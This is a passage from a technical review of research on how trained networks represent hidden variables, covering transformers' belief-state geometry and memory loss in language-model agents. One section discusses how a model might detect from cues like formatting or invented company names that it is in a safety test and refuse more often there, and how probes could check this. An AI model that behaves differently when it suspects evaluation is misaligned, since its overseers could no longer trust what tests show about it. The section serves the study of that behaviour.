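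Geiger and colleagues develop this into a philosophical reply. They place the theorem in a tradition that goes back to Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that ordinary physical objects implement computations if the rules of interpretation are loose enough. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, since the mapping lets an experimenter control the network. But they argue that not every such claim explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

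One example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child checks each pair for sameness and then compares the results, they should also succeed with pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If they fail, their internal state did not represent sameness in general.

The same idea helps distinguish a memory that means "the bit is left" from one that means "go left", which exchanges in the cue task cannot do because both give the same result, 0.104. Suppose the experimenter tells the agent at the blank screen that the choice must be the opposite of the bit. An agent that understands the instruction and remembers which side is more likely can reverse its choice. An agent that stored only "go left" must know that this was its plan for the old rule before it can reverse it. Success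 would not prove that the memory was about the bit, but immediate failure would be evidence against the agent having a general-purpose record of the bit.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions is not enough by itself. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear mapping can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes inputs and another that influences the output. Suppose one unit in the cue-task network is −1 for a red screen border and +1 for a blue one, and the agent never uses this unit. A second unit determines the choice, left if negative and right if positive. The second unit is −0.4 in two episodes with different borders, so the agent is about to go left in both.

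The experimenter exchanges the sum of the two units between episodes and leaves their difference alone. In the red episode, the sum is −1.4 and the difference, border minus choice, is −0.6. Replacing that sum with the blue episode's 0.6 changes the choice unit to 0.6 and sends the agent right. Putting the red episode's sum into the blue episode changes the choice unit to −1.4, and the agent still goes left. The exchange has transferred a difference in the border unit, which the agent doesn't use, to the choice unit. This makes it look as if a stored border colour decides the choice, with blue for right and red for left.

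Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this pattern in a language model, Llama 3.1, that adds two-digit numbers. Using a slightly extended rotation, they located a two-dimensional part of its activity that seemed to hold the carried 1. Exchanging this part could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they deleted it, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and deleting random parts of the same size left accuracy at 99.1. This suggests the model did not need that part to add correctly, though they caution that the small drop is strong evidence rather than proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

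An experimenter should therefore delete the state as well as exchange it. In the border example, deleting the border unit would leave every choice unchanged, whereas deleting the only record of the majority side would reduce the cue-task agent's performance to 0.5.

### The missing restriction

Conant and Ashby, like Richens and Everitt, infer internal structure from successful behaviour. Geiger and colleagues compare this work with the triviality theorem and observe that none of the results restricts the mapping between the structure and the agent's internal states, or establishes how the agent represents anything. The same is true of Nayebi's aliasing theorem.

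A claim that the agent represents the hidden bit therefore has to specify the form of the representation. For example, one direction in the network's activity at the blank screen might separate left from right. Swapping the activity along this direction would reduce accuracy to 0.104, deleting it would reduce accuracy to 0.5, and all of this would hold on episodes not used to find the direction. An experiment could refute these claims, but the agent's score can't establish them, because a scrambled copy of the agent could score 0.896 and fail every test. The reason to expect a particular form has to come from the network's design, its training or direct measurement. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restriction to differ between kinds of system and between tasks.

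## What trained networks turn out to carry

An agent's score does not determine the form of its memory, so researchers have to measure that form. Most train networks on processes whose rules they wrote themselves, so that they can calculate the correct belief after every history and compare it with the network's activity. Many of these networks make predictions but never choose actions, so their score is the accuracy of their predictions.

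### Networks trained to predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained small recurrent networks on a task from research on dopamine in mice. A mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. The reward always comes in one version of the task, but in the other it is left out of 10 per cent of trials without any signal, so the waiting mouse can't observe whether a reward is still on its way. The probability that a reward is coming is 0.9 when the odour appears. If no reward has come by the time half of them usually would have, that probability has fallen to 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82.

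The networks' only objective was to predict future reward, with nearer rewards counting for more, and they received no information about the hidden states or correct beliefs. Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks with 50 units each on both versions. They then fitted a linear map from each network's activity to the correct belief, which assigns a probability to each of 25 states (stages of waiting for an odour or for a reward). The table gives R², the share of the variation in beliefs that the map reproduced on new trials.

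| Version of the task | R² before training | R² after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward always comes | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Reward sometimes fails to come | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Training made the networks more belief-like, but R² was already about three fifths of its final value before training. The correct belief depends mostly on how long ago the last odour and the last reward came, and even a random recurrent network's activity reflects its inputs for a while after they end. Hennig and colleagues also trained only the final readout of some networks and left the recurrent weights random. When those weights were suitably strong, the networks predicted reward almost as well as the fully trained ones, and a linear map could recover beliefs from them too.

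Trained networks differed from random ones in how long their activity took to settle after an event. The correct belief returns to its resting value about 15 time steps after an odour without a reward, and about 10 steps after a reward. Every trained network likewise took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. The best random networks took about 200 steps after either event.

Networks with only two units matched the reward predictions of a model that used exact beliefs, but a linear map recovered beliefs from them much less accurately than from larger networks. Hennig and colleagues conclude that a network can predict reward without a belief-like representation, and that beliefs are one solution among several.

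Their result supports this conclusion for the linear form of the belief, but less clearly for the information in it. The output of a linear map from two numbers can vary in only two dimensions, while the belief varies in 24, so R² would be low even if the two numbers determined the belief exactly. For example, one unit could record the time since the odour, but no linear map could turn that number into separate peaks of probability for each stage of the wait.

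The activity of these networks carries information about the hidden state, and a linear map can recover much of it. But none of the measurements altered the activity, so they don't show that the reward predictions depend on the part of it that the map uses.

A second task from the same paper has a hidden variable that lasts longer. Trials come in blocks of five. The reward is small throughout some blocks and large throughout others, and no signal marks the change. Between trials, the trained networks' activity rested in one of two places, depending on the block. Without any input, activity from both kinds of block eventually drifted to the same place, but it stayed separate for longer than any gap in the training data, which was long enough to predict the next reward.

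### Beliefs as a pattern in transformer activity

Predicting the next token is more demanding than predicting average reward. The score depends on the probability given to each possible token, so the network is in effect scored on bets at all odds.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each state favours one of the tokens, and the state may change at every step. An observer's belief about the state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule, and the points the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

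The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activity after its last layer, a list of 64 numbers, to the triangle, and the map reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it held when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the input sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map sent every sequence to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

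For this process, part of the result follows from perfect prediction alone. In one setting from *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), a token has probability 0.48 in the state that favours it and 0.26 in the other two. Its overall probability is therefore 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in that state, so a prediction of 0.37 corresponds to a belief of exactly one half. Anyone with a perfect network's predictions could calculate its full belief this way. The activity behind those predictions must therefore carry the belief in some form, and the experiment shows that the form is linear.

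The 2024 paper by Shai and colleagues includes a second process, in which the next prediction reveals much less. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. For an observer who knows that the first bit of a cycle has just appeared, the next bit is random whether the first was 0 or 1, so the two histories call for the same prediction. Once the second bit appears, however, they call for opposite predictions about the third. A perfect predictor therefore has to represent the two histories differently somewhere, although its final layer can treat them alike until the second bit appears.

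An ideal observer of this process has 36 distinct beliefs. The trained network represented all of them linearly only in the combined activity of its layers, not in any single layer. There, the distances between pairs of beliefs matched the correct distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for differences in the next-token prediction. The network thus kept distinctions that are useful only for later predictions. The evidence for a linear form is somewhat weaker here than for the fractal, because the combined activity is a longer vector, which gives a linear map more freedom to fit 36 points.

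The task doesn't require the linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts the same three-bit process perfectly, yet its activity doesn't represent the beliefs linearly. Training produced a linear code even though a different code would have scored just as well. Shai and colleagues also note that they showed only that the beliefs are present, and did not test whether the network uses them for Bayesian updates.

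### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule updates the previous belief with one observation at a time. A transformer layer processes every position at once, so it can't pass a belief from one token to the next. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what one-layer transformers do instead on the three-state process.

Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, starts from the belief an observer would hold without any evidence and adds a separate correction for each token, as though that token were the only one. Older tokens count for less because the hidden state may have changed since. If the state moves to each of the other two with probability x, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. With x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, so a token from two steps back has about 0.30 of its original weight.

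Adding up separate corrections does not generally give the correct belief. In the cue task, the belief starts at 0.5 and each cue raises or lowers it by 0.3. Earlier corrections do not shrink because the hidden bit never changes.

| Cues | Sum of separate corrections | Correct belief in left |
|---|---|---|
| Three left | 1.4 | 0.985 |
| Two left, one right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One left, two right | 0.2 | 0.2 |
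| Three right | −0.4 | 0.015 |

Two of the sums aren't possible probabilities. But the four sums separate the cue sequences exactly as the four beliefs do, so a later step can convert them into the right values. Piotrowski and colleagues found these two steps in their networks. The activity after attention formed a fractal close to the one that separate corrections would produce, and the next stage of the layer stretched and compressed it into the fractal of correct beliefs.

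Their account also predicts that a single attention head, one unit of this mechanism, will fail when x is above one third. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so a token that counts in favour of a state after one step counts against it after the next. A single head can't reproduce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. With a second head, whose contributions point the opposite way, the networks recovered the full pattern.

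The form of the inference in these networks therefore comes from the architecture, and Piotrowski and colleagues could derive it in advance. Their formula fits the activity after attention best when the tokens are moderately informative about the state. They tested it only on small networks and this one family of processes.

### Several hidden variables at once

A situation usually has more than one hidden feature, and the number of dimensions in a joint belief about them grows quickly with the number of features. Five independent variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint belief varies in 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs vary in only ten, two for each variable. If the variables stay independent given the observations, each version can be computed from the other, so neither can score higher than the other.

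In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data from five such sources. Each token stood for one combination of the five sources' outputs, but nothing in the 432 tokens revealed this. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activity, while the joint belief would have needed 135. Linear maps recovered the belief about each source, and the directions for different sources were close to perpendicular. A network four times as wide, which had ample room for the joint belief, gave similar results.

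The experimenters then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made separate beliefs about each hidden variable less accurate. Suppose, for example, that a token reports two fair hidden bits correctly with probability 0.8 and is random otherwise. After a token that reports left for both, the probability that both are left is 0.85, and the probability for each bit alone is 0.9. Separate beliefs would imply 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the pair. The error grows if the observer then learns that the second bit is right, not left. The token must have been random, so the correct belief about the first bit drops to one half, but an observer with separate beliefs would keep it at 0.9.

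The transformers still came to use about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later added dimensions and predicted better. With little noise, they kept the compact code throughout, although it discarded useful information. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward separate beliefs. The team trained the networks without an explicit penalty on large weights, so the compact code did not depend on one.

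Some trained networks predict well using a compact code other than the usual belief state, which gives a probability for each hidden state. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) studies ordinary random processes whose future can be predicted from a short vector that follows the mathematics of quantum states, or a more general mathematics. Probabilities for hidden states would need many more dimensions. Recurrent networks and transformers both learned the shorter vectors. These vectors are predictive states, which determine the probabilities of future observations but need not give the probability of each hidden state.

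Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, went on to test whether networks use the hidden variables they represent. Their data came from two simple random machines, each taking the other's output as its input. A transformer predicted the next token from these outputs, so the machines' internal states were the hidden variables. Linear maps recovered the beliefs about both machines with an R² of at least 0.992.

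The experimenters then took the part of the network's activity that held the belief about one machine and replaced it with the corresponding activity from another sequence. If the network uses this belief, its prediction should change to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. On a scale where 0 per cent means the replacement had no effect and 100 per cent means the altered network predicted as accurately as the unaltered one, the result was about 98 per cent. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions.

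This network meets the criteria of information, access and use. It also partly meets the criterion of misrepresentation, because a false belief about one machine skewed its predictions in the expected direction. However, Ehrlich and colleagues report that they could steer predictions this way for only some of the processes they tried.

Hiding part of a process's output can also increase the amount that a network has to keep track of. In one set of processes, each made of two machines, an observer who saw both outputs could hold separate beliefs about the machines, which took 8 dimensions. Hiding one machine's output made the two beliefs depend on each other, and the correct joint belief then took about 22. Transformers trained with both outputs needed an average of 16 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variation in their activity, compared with 27 for those trained with one output.

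### Where networks differ

Networks that solve the same task can still differ in whatever the task doesn't determine. The clearest example among these experiments is the version of the mouse task in which the reward always comes. Training never includes a long wait without a reward, so a network's score doesn't depend on what it would do during one. When Hennig and colleagues tested the networks on such a wait, the time they took to return to rest varied widely, and two of them could stay in their waiting state indefinitely.

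In the version of the task where the reward was sometimes omitted, a network that kept predicting reward for too long would make errors. Most networks trained on this version returned to their resting state soon after the last possible reward time, and all of them did so sooner than any network trained on the other version. Omitting the reward on some trials made the task harder and the networks' solutions more similar.

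Shai and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment on five hidden sources with recurrent networks. In the smaller networks, ten dimensions explained 95 per cent of the variation, much as in the transformers. Wider networks spread the variation over more dimensions, as did even modestly wide LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep). Linear maps still recovered all five beliefs from every network.

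None of these comparisons varied the penalty on large weights. Braun and colleagues' exact results for two-layer networks suggest that such a penalty would reduce the variety by removing activity the task doesn't need.

### The right variable without a better score

If good performance often depends on inferring a hidden variable, a network might do better when forced to infer it. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on in-context learning, in which a network learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

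Suppose the examples are 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, and the network must predict the output for 5. The hidden variable is the slope, 2. The network can infer the slope and multiply, which gives 10. It can also average the example outputs, giving the most weight to the examples nearest 5. Averaging works well between the examples but cannot give an answer above 6, the largest example output.

Mittal and colleagues suspected that transformers generalize badly because they blend the examples they are given. An ordinary transformer can compare the new question directly with every example. To prevent this, the researchers built a version in which one part of the network compresses the examples into a short vector, and a second part sees only that vector and the question.

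They trained both designs on regression and classification problems, pattern puzzles from intelligence tests, a game about combining stones and potions, and data from experiments that switch off genes. Both designs did well on new cases like those in training, and the ordinary transformer was usually slightly better. They then tested regression and classification on questions drawn from a range three times as wide, and the other tasks on new combinations of familiar hidden features. The bottleneck again gave no clear advantage. In regression, every network did much worse on the wider range, though the ordinary transformer's performance fell slightly less than the others'.

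As intended, the bottleneck's short vector often contained the correct hidden variable, but the second part of the network used it poorly. When Mittal and colleagues replaced that part with the true rule for turning the hidden variable into an answer, performance on unfamiliar cases improved substantially. A network can evidently extract the slope from the examples and still fail to multiply it correctly by a number larger than those it was trained on.

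This doesn't contradict the aliasing theorems, which let us infer an agent's information from its score but not the reverse. It does count against treating a decoded hidden variable as a sign of general competence. The vector carried the variable in an accessible form, but the rest of the network used it properly only for familiar questions. The ordinary transformer's equal score is also no evidence that it had inferred the variable, because it could look back at the examples at any time.

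### Whether a model registers a test

For a language model, one practically important hidden variable is whether a conversation is a safety test or ordinary use. Shai and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model has to infer from context which user it is dealing with, because different users behave like separate processes in the training data. If the text of safety tests differs from that of ordinary conversations, a model could learn to tell them apart in the same way.

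Suppose a model refuses a certain request, worded identically each time, in 95 per cent of tests and 80 per cent of ordinary conversations. By the data processing inequality, whatever the model's design, the distributions of its internal state in the two settings must differ by a total variation distance of at least 0.15. If the settings are equally common, an optimal classifier given that state could identify the setting correctly at least 57.5 per cent of the time.

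The difference in behaviour doesn't prove that the model has a concept of being tested. Test prompts may have longer instructions, tidier formatting or invented company names, and the model may be responding to any of these. Its internal state would then carry information about the setting without containing anything a person would translate as "this is a test". The argument gives no reason to expect that a simple probe could find the difference.

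A probe that succeeds can mislead in the opposite way. If test prompts are tidier than ordinary ones, a probe that detects tidiness will classify them well, even if the model behaves the same in both settings. The usual controls apply, with the prompt text as the raw history and tests written in a different style as the new inputs. If changing the model's activity along the probe's direction raised the refusal rate in ordinary conversations from 80 towards 95 per cent, that would show that the model's behaviour depends on that direction. Even then, the direction might represent something that usually accompanies tests, such as a formal tone.

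Equal refusal rates wouldn't settle the question either, because a model can represent the distinction without acting on it, just as an agent in the cue task can encode the order of the cues without using it.

### When an agent loses part of its history

Agents built on language models often work on tasks too long to fit in their context, so the surrounding software shortens, summarizes or discards earlier material. Because these agents' memory is largely text, an experimenter can remove a piece of information and put it back without decoding the network's activity.

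Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, first define how much an agent has to retain. They group all histories that require the same outputs whatever happens next. If there are N groups, the agent needs at least log₂ N bits to be sure of a correct result. In one of their examples, an agent may have explored some code in any of six ways, and now only has to name the file to edit and the kind of date it should return. The six histories lead to four different answers, so the agent needs at least two bits.

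This measure counts memory states, not information about the hidden bit. A majority agent must distinguish three situations after the second cue, which requires log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The measure is stricter than Nayebi's bound because it requires a correct result in every case, while his theorem allows errors. Neither assumes anything about the format of the memory.

Mehrotra and colleagues then gave agents chains of simple operations in which later steps depended on earlier results. In one task, the agents alternately stored and recalled values. Up to eight earlier values could matter, but the software kept only the last four. When a step failed because its value was gone, the experimenters repeated it with the missing value restored, with an irrelevant value of the same length added, or with nothing added. They ran similar comparisons on two other tasks, one about finding maximums and one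 about running sums. In the running-sums task, the software discarded whatever the agent had used least recently.

| Task | Nothing added | Irrelevant value added | Missing result restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store and recall | 11.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Finding maximums | 64.2% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Running sums | 41.0% | 44.4% | 93.4% |

The first row averages over four language models. Accuracy on maximums was fairly high even with the value missing, because losing a number often doesn't change which one is largest. On running sums, the rule for discarding results removed some that the agent still needed, even though the memory had room for all 16 that could matter. Keeping exactly the last 16 also gave 93.4 per cent.

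One lost result can cause many errors. In a run of 64 sums, 19 steps failed because an input was missing and another 26 because they used an earlier wrong answer. The agent made no independent arithmetic mistakes.

Letting models manage their own notes, instead of automatically discarding the least recently used material, helped only the stronger models. Accuracy on the store-and-recall task rose from 66 to 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 65 to 75 per cent for GPT-5.6, but fell from 62 to 44 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

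These experiments show that the agents' answers depended on particular pieces of earlier information. They provide no evidence about how the models represented that information once it was back in the context.

Outside such controlled tasks, the link between memory demands and failure is harder to see. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated the peak demand in 3,592 runs of OpenHands, a software agent that edits code. Runs with higher demand failed more often, but the association was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for run length and task difficulty. A coding agent can usually reopen a file when it needs a detail, so it may not have to keep that detail in internal memory. How reliably agents reopen files may matter more. In a separate comparison, Mehrotra and colleagues found that agents reread relevant files less as the amount of intervening text grew, and that this decline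 was about 5 per cent steeper in failed runs for each doubling of that amount.
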